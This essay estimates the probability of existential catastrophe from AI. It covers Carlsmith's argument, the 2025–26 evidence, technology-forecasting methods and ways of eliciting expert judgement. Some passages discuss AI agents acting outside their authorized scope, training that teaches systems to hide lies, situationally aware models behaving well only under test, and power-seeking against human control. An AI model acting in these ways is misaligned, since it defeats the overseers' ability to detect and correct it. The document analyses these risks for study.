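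Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, put the risk above 77 percent. He used three probabilities: 85 percent that APS systems become feasible, 95 percent that safe ones are much harder to build, and 95 percent that existential catastrophe follows if both are true. His feasibility estimate is only 10 points above Thorstad's, but they differ much more on the risk of losing control of such systems. Soares's last two steps give a combined probability of 90 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for Carlsmith's last four premises and about 0.00015 percent for Thorstad's.

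Soares's argument rests partly on alignment being extremely hard, but he also expects governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail even if it were only moderately hard. He thinks few AI systems will be capable enough to cause a very damaging failure but weak enough for people to correct afterwards, which removes much of Carlsmith's hope in the fourth and fifth premises. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

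If they are right, estimates for the century depend almost entirely on whether anyone builds superhuman AI. But a 95 percent probability at each step leaves very little room for luck, partial solutions or public fear to change the outcome. People have given up or restricted some technologies that once seemed inevitable. Carlsmith mentions human cloning and the decline of nuclear power in some countries after accidents. His counterexample is climate change, which has continued for decades after scientists agreed about the danger. One reviewer thought this comparison too gloomy, because almost anyone can emit carbon dioxide while only a few organizations could build APS systems.

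### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

The evidence is clearest on capability. By July 2026 an AI system had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Ord told Wiblin he was impressed because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. AI systems also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The first premise requires AI systems to outperform the best humans only at some powerful tasks, and 44 years remain before the deadline, so a probability close to 100 percent seems reasonable. The spread of commercial agents is good evidence for the second premise.

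An AI system could outperform people at some tasks and still be unable to defeat them. In the same interview, Ord said that he still expected at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a leading model. He also thought that a superintelligent system trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate who has never held a job. It could need six months to 20 years, depending on the work, to gain the experience that senior positions require. This delay would give people more time to notice and correct problems.

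AI companies increasingly use AI to develop new AI, which affects the control premises as well as the first premise. Carlsmith warned in 2021 that automating this work could speed up progress so much that people would have little time to learn from early failures. Ord thinks this probably won't lead to an explosion of ever faster improvement, but he finds one credible. He says much depends on whether progress comes mainly from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or from rare new ideas, which they haven't yet shown they can produce. He considers even a temporary acceleration dangerous.

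Developers also disclosed cases in 2026 in which AI agents had acted outside their authorized scope. Carlsmith calls misbehaviour by systems that people can still correct a "warning shot", and he thinks it should make people more worried about the third premise. How much more depends on how surprising the behaviour would have been if alignment were easy. If such cases were twice as likely when the third premise is true, Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise would rise to 57 percent, and the total, which treats the first premise as certain, would rise from 7.9 to 11.3 percent. But warnings can also lead to better safeguards. If they reduced the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 25 percent, the total would fall to 7.1 percent.

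Carlsmith gives three reasons not to count on that response. People may notice a problem without solving it. For example, training that punishes detected lies may teach a system to tell lies nobody detects. More capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so incidents could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. And some developers may go ahead even when everyone knows about the danger.

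His second reason also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists situational awareness as a separate condition in its version of Carlsmith's argument. A system with situational awareness knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use, so it could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Before they answer, many current models write out their reasoning in words that people can read, which is a partial remedy. Ord calls this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. He thinks that research which gave it up for more capable models could be among the most harmful ever done.

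None of this evidence measures the chance of an existential catastrophe. No known AI incident has come close to causing the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise, and even that would be far from permanent disempowerment. Incidents show that agents sometimes do things their developers didn't intend, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would keep pursuing power against determined opposition, or whether it would succeed. People still have to rely mostly on argument to assess the fifth premise.

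Changes in method can also move an estimate more than new evidence does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reassesses 11 claims in the argument for catastrophe and finds that events since mid-2025 have made catastrophe somewhat more likely. But most of the increase in the final estimate came from a decision to trust those claims more. The allowance for outside considerations previously reduced the result by more than a factor of ten, and now reduces it only from 42.22 to 17.42 percent. The estimate is less precise than its decimal places suggest, because a single choice about method has such a large effect on it.

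### Loss of control, misuse and concentration of power

In all the scenarios so far, AI systems act against human intentions. AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe while following human instructions. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in a war. Concentration of power means that a small group uses AI to gain control that nobody else can challenge. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and obedient AI could replace them. If such a regime lasted forever, it would be an existential catastrophe even though at least a few people had kept control of the AI.

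Carlsmith states that his 5 percent excludes scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, as well as alignment failures that don't involve power-seeking. Ord's 1 in 10 is for unaligned AI, and Fodor also left out misuse. Lifland gave 30 percent for Carlsmith's scenario and about 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe involving AI, so he attributes 5 to 10 percentage points to other routes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* divides its total almost equally between loss of control and everything else. If the philosopher who answered "0 to 10 percent" meant every catastrophe involving AI, Carlsmith's 5 percent covers only some of those catastrophes.

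Adding the missing dangers takes some care, because solving one problem can leave more room for another. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and, if people keep control, a 5 percent chance that a small group uses it to rule permanently. The total is

0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145

or 14.5 percent. If researchers solved alignment completely, the total would fall by 9.5 points, not 10, since would-be dictators would also have reliable AI in the futures that researchers had saved. The dangers may be connected in other ways. A country that fears its rival will use AI to dominate it has a reason to deploy its own systems before anyone has tested them properly, which makes loss of control more likely. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers criticized him for neglecting such connections, and added that harm from misuse might itself provide the warning that leads people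 to control AI better.

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is a question about values, which experiments cannot settle. Carlsmith is 95 percent confident in the premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, put it at 50 percent, because the goals of AI systems that escaped correction might differ only subtly from human goals, or even be better. Carlsmith agrees that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, especially if some systems are conscious and have interests of their own, but he objects to people losing power by accident, before they understand what they are giving up. Replacing his 95 percent with Aschenbrenner's 50 would lower the original product from 5.1 to 2.7 percent without changing the chance that humans lose control.

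## Why technological change is hard to forecast

MacAskill and Ord both brought forward their dates for very capable AI within a few years of publishing their risk estimates. Those estimates were meant to cover about a century, so it matters whether a more careful forecaster could have foreseen the progress. Some technologies improve steadily enough for people to extrapolate a decade or two ahead, but experts have often misjudged when a particular capability would arrive, sometimes expecting it far too late and sometimes far too early.

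### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that part of the future is unpredictable in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked theories that claim to foretell the course of history, as he thought Marxism did. As an article in Mises Wire summarizes his argument, the growth of knowledge influences human history, and nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper thought the growth of knowledge was unpredictable because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery.

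That reason applies to predicting the content of a discovery, but forecasters can still estimate whether one will happen by a given date. A mathematician can't write out the future proof of a theorem without proving it herself, but she can say that somebody will probably prove it within 20 years, and she may be right without any idea how the proof will go. Similarly, a forecaster can define a capability by its results, such as AI that runs a company without human help, and give a probability that it will exist by 2050. Popper himself accepted predictions about what will happen under stated conditions.

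The argument also matters less once scientists have made the basic discovery and only engineering remains. It is strongest against claims to have listed every dangerous technology of the century, so it supports allowing for unforeseen ones, as Ord does.

### Atomic energy and the chain reaction

Rutherford made his remark about moonshine in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. He was dismissing the idea that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that scientists had been speculating about this energy for more than three decades. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford, compared the earth to a storehouse of explosives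 that might lack only a detonator. Nothing of the kind had happened by 1933, and newspaper stories about atomic energy irritated Rutherford.

He also had a sound technical reason for doubt. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, who worked in his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. The physics blog Backreaction, in *Advent calendar 23* (2011), compares the method to making antimatter in a particle accelerator and burning it as fuel, and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context. This is a fair defence of the words quoted above, but according to another record of the speech, he added that people were not likely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value, which was a forecast about methods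 he did not know.

Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. A year earlier he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913, in which countries destroy the world's major cities with atomic bombs in 1956. He kept wondering whether Rutherford could be wrong, and by his own account the answer came to him at a traffic light on Southampton Row. The BBC's *A Point of View* notes that he told the story twice, with slightly different details.

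His idea depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton. Suppose a nucleus of some element absorbs one neutron, splits, and releases two. Those two can split two more nuclei, which release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 nuclei would be splitting, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Nobody would have to spend energy accelerating each particle, so Rutherford's technical objection would no longer apply.

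Szilard had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He suspected beryllium, which looked unstable because the published mass of helium was wrong. He thought £2,000 would pay for a test of all 92 elements, but other physicists showed little enthusiasm. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei split.

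Experts still disagreed about what would follow. Szilard discussed the chain reaction with the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Enrico Fermi for his opinion. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that Fermi called it a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction, in December 1942. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built a nuclear weapon, it would be the next generation, but the United States dropped two on Japan in 1945.

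Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist, and one of his own colleagues had discovered the neutron, the particle that made a nuclear chain reaction possible. He was wrong because he judged whether nuclear energy could be harnessed by the methods he knew. An expert's explanation of why current methods can't work is strong evidence about those methods, but much weaker evidence that the goal is out of reach.

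However, the story is famous because the dismissal was proved wrong so quickly, and people rarely retell the dismissals that turned out to be right. Anyone who believed the enthusiasts of 1900 had to wait more than 40 years for a working reactor.

### Fusion power

Fusion has a very different history. Physicists worked out where its energy comes from long before they discovered fission. In 1922 the scientist F. W. Aston told the British Association that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. By the early 1950s, hydrogen bombs had shown that people could release this energy on a large scale.

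No fusion plant supplies a power grid today, though some experts thought decades ago that one might by now. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported in 1955 that the physicist Homi Bhabha expected useful electricity from fusion by 1975 and insisted that he was being conservative. According to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, David Rose predicted in 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003.

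Scientists understood the principle of fusion but couldn't say how long the engineering would take, so the delay had little to do with missing knowledge of the kind Popper had in mind. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* describes the practical difficulty of holding a gas at hundreds of millions of degrees a few feet from magnets that have to stay extremely cold. Fission, by contrast, needed a discovery nobody could have described in advance, and a working reactor followed that discovery within four years.

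*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) collected 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 about how far away fusion was, and fitted a curve to those about the first plant to supply electricity. On that curve, fusion was 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022, which gives predicted dates of about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The predicted date slipped over the first two decades but stayed the same over the last, as one would expect if forecasters had begun to track real progress.

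But the evidence for that is weak. Takeda and colleagues counted any published number as a forecast, including about ten quotations of the joke that fusion is always 30, 40 or 50 years away. They also admit that they could not design a fully systematic search.

In *Fusion power's future* (Physics Today), a researcher with 60 years in the field repeats the joke that a fusion reactor was 10 years away when the programme was 10 years old, and 20 years away when it was 20 years old. He adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Repeated missed forecasts are therefore a poor reason to conclude that a technology will never arrive, whether fusion or human-level AI.

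### Extrapolating a trend

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of relying on anyone's enthusiasm or irritation. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies get cheaper by a fairly constant percentage each year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the errors in such extrapolations should be and checked the result against historical data.

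They use the logarithm of cost, because equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage changes. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The noise is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The effect of a shock doesn't fade. If a shortage makes solar panels 10 percent more expensive this year, the model forecasts that they will stay 10 percent above the path forecast before the shortage.

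A forecaster who has *m* past yearly changes can estimate μ from their average and extend the line τ years ahead. The variance of the error in log cost is then

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term in the forecast error comes from shocks that will accumulate between now and the forecast date, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend. A small error in the slope barely affects a forecast for next year, but the resulting error grows in proportion to the horizon, and its variance grows with the square of the horizon. More past data reduces the second term but not the first.

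Suppose that the yearly noise is 0.1, or about 10 percent, and that a forecaster has 25 years of data. For a forecast 10 years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/25 = 14. One standard deviation is 0.1 × √14 = 0.37 in log cost, so the actual cost could easily be 1.45 times higher or lower than the forecast. For 75 years, roughly the rest of the century, the bracket is

75 + 75²/25 = 75 + 225 = 300

One standard deviation is 0.1 × √300 = 1.73, which is a factor of about 5.6 in either direction. Two standard deviations are a factor of about 32. Three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about the slope. If the slope were known exactly, one standard deviation would still be a factor of 2.4.

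The direction of change can still be clear. If the natural log of a technique's cost falls by 0.1 a year, the central forecast after 75 years is an 1,800-fold drop, and the range within one standard deviation runs from a 320-fold to a 10,000-fold drop. This trend is reliable enough to predict that the technique will become cheaper, but it may not be enough to predict whether a hobbyist will be able to afford it in 2060.

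Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next. They used costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years, each using only the five yearly changes before the forecast date. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

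The main reason seems to be that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, so the shocks add up faster than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond extend the formula to allow for this and for the forecaster's need to estimate the noise. With both corrections, the factor of 5.6 in the example becomes about 12.

Even this may be too narrow for a forecast to 2100. The test stops at 20 years, and trends have more time to break over 75. At the longer horizons in the test, progress was also slightly slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs were not clearly falling. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of a new technology doesn't know whether its costs will clearly fall.

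Technologies that improve quickly are even harder to forecast, because they also tend to have larger shocks. For DNA sequencing, with 13 years of data and yearly noise of 0.83, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of a factor of about 430 after only 20 years. The falling cost of reading genomes is part of Ord's case for taking engineered pandemics seriously. It supports the claim that biology is changing fast, but it isn't enough to predict how cheap sequencing will be in 2045.

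When forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law agree, the second adds little evidence because both extend the same history. Wright's law relates cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time, but *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that in the vast majority of cases the two methods miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Why a cost trend doesn't date a capability

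Costs are convenient to forecast because a dollar per watt means the same thing from year to year. An estimate of existential risk, however, depends on when people or AI systems will be able to do something new. To predict that date from trends in cost or performance, a forecaster has to know how cheap or powerful the input must become before the new ability appears, and this threshold is usually unknown.

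Suppose the natural log of a technology's cost falls by exactly 0.1 every year. One expert thinks a certain capability needs a thousandfold drop in cost, and another thinks it needs a hundred-thousandfold drop. The first expects it in 69 years and the second in 115, a difference of 46 years, even though they agree completely about the trend. If the technology improved as fast as transistors, whose log cost fell by about 0.5 a year, their forecasts would differ by only nine years. This is one reason rapid progress can make some forecasts easier, even though it makes the costs themselves less predictable.

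Trend data sometimes omit the quantity that matters. A physicist who plotted the efficiency of particle accelerators up to 1933 would have had no reason to expect a chain reaction, because it works without an accelerator. Similarly, the falling price of DNA synthesis does little to predict when somebody will understand biology well enough to design a germ with particular properties. Progress can be hard to track even for simple products. Farmer and Lafond point out that television sets improved so much in quality that their price alone is a poor measure of progress.

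### How accurate experts have been

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts, who may know about a coming breakthrough or a physical limit that past data cannot reveal. Their record is not very good. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis et al., 2021) cites reviews that found many past forecasts inaccurate and seriously overconfident, with the actual value too often falling outside the range the experts had given.

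*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert and model forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from earlier surveys. The model forecasts came from four trend models, some based on time and others on how much of the technology people had installed, using the data available in various past years. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to contain those costs.

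However, both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. That would explain why all the methods erred in the same direction, and forecasts of AI could fail in the same way because investment and regulation can change quickly there too. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Six technologies from one industry are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the other evidence of overconfidence.

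The best-known study of AI predictions was partly wrong for a time. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when people would create AI and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years in the future. It also reported that experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

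Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison between experts and non-experts to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, from AI Impacts, explains that one clue was that the public dataset does not divide people into experts and non-experts. The study is therefore no longer evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the subject. The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead is a separate finding and still a reason for suspicion, because a date that far off is close enough to be interesting but too distant for anyone to check soon.

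People who publish predictions may also be unusual. The few well-known public predictions of human-level AI from before 1980 were too early. But when Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the 1970s, most of the computer scientists thought it would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Collections of famous quotations therefore probably make the field look more overoptimistic than it was. The same caution applies to *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), which concluded from five case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

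### AI forecasts that have come due

Recent forecasts are easier to assess because researchers wrote the questions in advance and recorded everyone's answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament, mainly to study the risks discussed in the next section. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the results.

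Several questions were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The benchmarks included MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

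| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One outcome that forecasters gave a 9 percent chance would not prove them wrong, since such outcomes should happen 9 percent of the time. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the questions were related, because a forecaster who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all of them. The table is therefore better evidence of one large error than of four separate ones. The panels that expected AI to match a team of virologists only after 2030 also underestimated its progress.

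Participants in the tournament also made large errors in the other direction, overestimating progress in two climate technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

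The specialists expected more progress in both fields than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect general optimism about their own subjects as much as special insight. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. That makes the rules look better than they would on a question about a real break with the past. Even so, the result should make people less confident that their judgement will improve on a trend, especially given the similar result for energy costs.

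### Task lengths and the limit of measurement

A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, tries to avoid this by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80 percent of the time.

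The Forecasting Research Institute asked about this measure in April and May 2026, in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey began and before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was most of the increase the panel had expected by the end of the year.

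The same panel also forecast when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Getting there from 3 hours 6 minutes takes about 1.4 doublings. In January 2026 METR calculated that its 50 percent horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. If the 80 percent horizon grows at either rate, it will reach eight hours by early 2027. The experts' median forecast therefore implies a marked slowdown. They may have good reasons to expect one, but forecasters who expected AI to slow down have done badly so far.

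Longer extrapolations depend heavily on the chosen rate. Over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 13, while one of 89 days multiplies it by almost 300. The faster rate comes from less data, and a March correction to METR's method lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent. The slower rate averages over years when companies were spending far less on AI. Farmer and Lafond describe this choice between a long history and a recent one, and past data alone can't settle it.

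Current tests are also too short to measure the most capable models precisely. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could say only that the early Mythos model's 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, its results look much the same whether it could manage two days of work or two months. METR needs longer tasks to tell the difference, and these are expensive because skilled people have to complete them too. Forecasters therefore have less reliable data on their best trend as it approaches the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

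METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, but the tasks are mostly well-defined software work with a clear measure of success. A model that can do a week of such work might still fail at a week of persuading officials or running a laboratory, and even a precise estimate would not show how large that gap is.

### When general AI might arrive

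The LEAP panel also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined this as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

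The experts' date of 2050, which people often quote, applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the probability for each date by the 80 percent chance that it does gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On these figures, the chance of AGI reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to two separate questions, which may have come from different people.

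Others expect powerful AI much sooner, including Ord, whose median estimate is 2038. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found in earlier waves that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

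Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A survey that reports only the median, or even the spread of people's best guesses, therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty. For example, two experts whose medians are 2040 and 2060 may each think the other's date quite possible.

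The panel's expectations of AI have risen over time. In mid-2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, although most individuals' answers hardly changed.

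Forecast dates also differ partly because people define general AI differently. The LEAP definition is demanding, since AI lagging in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date. Its limit on cost has little to do with danger, because a government or a large company might run a system that cost 50 times as much as the people it replaced. Carlsmith's APS systems need to excel only at some tasks that bring power, so they could exist decades before the panel agreed that AGI had arrived. The panel's 2050 date is therefore not a forecast of when the danger would begin.

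## How experts are consulted and their answers combined

After forecasting what AI or biotechnology will be able to do, forecasters must still estimate how likely a catastrophe would then be. They have no trend to extend for that part of the estimate, so they have to ask people. The philosopher who answered "0 to 10 percent" may have used the simplest method, which is to talk to a few specialists and then make a judgement. Researchers have more careful methods but have seldom applied them to existential catastrophe. Whom they ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers can each make the result several times higher or lower.

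### Informal consultation

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about how likely various existential hazards are. Almost half of their sources, including every one they found on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

In their report, Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0 to 10 percent for AI. They reviewed the literature, held workshops and made individual judgements, but Beard and colleagues criticise them for having no transparent method for turning this work into probabilities. Rowe and Beard (2018) report in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that Pamlin and Armstrong's only source for the probability of unknown risks was an informal survey at a 2008 conference. Readers can't tell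 how much of such an estimate comes from the specialists and how much from the person who consulted them.

People also publish probabilities for reasons other than prediction. Rowe and Beard say that Martin Hellman understated the risk of nuclear war because he thought more people would take a lower figure seriously. The economist Nicholas Stern chose his widely cited figure for human extinction to justify the highest discount rate he thought defensible. Neither figure was its author's best guess, so it is a mistake to quote either as a forecast.

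In EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that people should adopt an impartial combination of everyone's judgements, with more weight on those who show signs of being reliable. He compares people to thermometers that measure truth. Each person takes in a question and produces a belief, and nobody knows exactly how accurate their own thermometer is. When people disagree, the fact that a belief is yours is no reason to prefer it. For example, if a philosopher thinks the risk is 0.5 percent and four equally reliable specialists say 5 percent, a simple average of the five estimates would be 4.1 percent.

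Beckstead had also advised people to test a view by explaining it to others, and to think twice if only an unusual group accepted it. By 2018 he thought such groups were right more often than he had believed. He says academic fields form around particular methods, and their members may distrust a sound argument that doesn't use them. He gives the example of some early AI safety work, which didn't look like a machine learning paper. If a specialist has never considered an argument, their disagreement is little evidence against it, so the philosopher has to ask for reasons as well as numbers.

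### Structured elicitation

In a structured elicitation, the organizers set the procedure before anyone gives a number. The best known is the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers the same questions privately and gives reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and experts whose answers are far from the rest have to justify them. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the process may continue for several rounds.

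Anonymity makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague or admit a mistake. But they may converge because they want to agree, and Rowe and Beard mention the objection that the procedure penalizes people with unusual opinions by giving them extra work. Sometimes they don't agree. In a Delphi study of hepatitis C, experts differed so much on the probabilities of death and of moving between stages of the disease that the organizers could not establish precise figures. For existential risk, a lack of agreement would be worth reporting, since published estimates often look more certain than they should.

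In a newer procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants argue with one another directly and then submit their final estimates anonymously. The procedure does not aim for consensus, and submitting anonymously removes the pressure to agree. But discussion can still push participants towards opposite extremes if they come to see themselves as members of rival camps.

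An interviewer can also help experts think about a question they would otherwise dismiss. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many rejected the idea and were unused to working with probabilities. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had the experts work out what properties it would need. In the end only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health authorities would always stop such a disease in time. With only a questionnaire, Manheim might have recorded several zeros that the experts could not defend.

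Roger Cooke's "classical" method gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organizer asks each expert about quantities whose true values the organizer knows or can soon find out. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, middle and high value, chosen so that the truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time and above the high value 5 percent of the time. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's range about twice. An expert whose range misses the truth ten times is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

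Suppose three experts put a risk at 1, 5 and 30 percent, and the test gives them weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The weighted average is

(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 5%) + (0 × 30%) = 2.2%

while the simple average is 12 percent. Several studies have found that Cooke's weights produce more accurate results than equal ones. For existential catastrophe, however, nobody can write test questions about past cases. An organizer could ask about AI progress next year or the size of recent disease outbreaks, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success on those questions relates to accuracy about the distant future. In the example, the expert who said 30 percent may be bad at estimating outbreaks and still right about extinction.

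Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on how rigorously they use evidence, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply them, and how useful the results are for policy and communication. The table gives their ratings for six of the methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
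| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by performance | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar procedures | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

They conclude that no method is best for every purpose, but that researchers should use Delphi and related methods much more. The ratings are informal opinions. In their 2018 working paper, Rowe and Beard had rated Cooke's method high for both rigour and uncertainty, and one person's opinion high for uncertainty. They defined the uncertainty criterion somewhat differently then, but the change in ratings is still a reason not to rely heavily on any single one.

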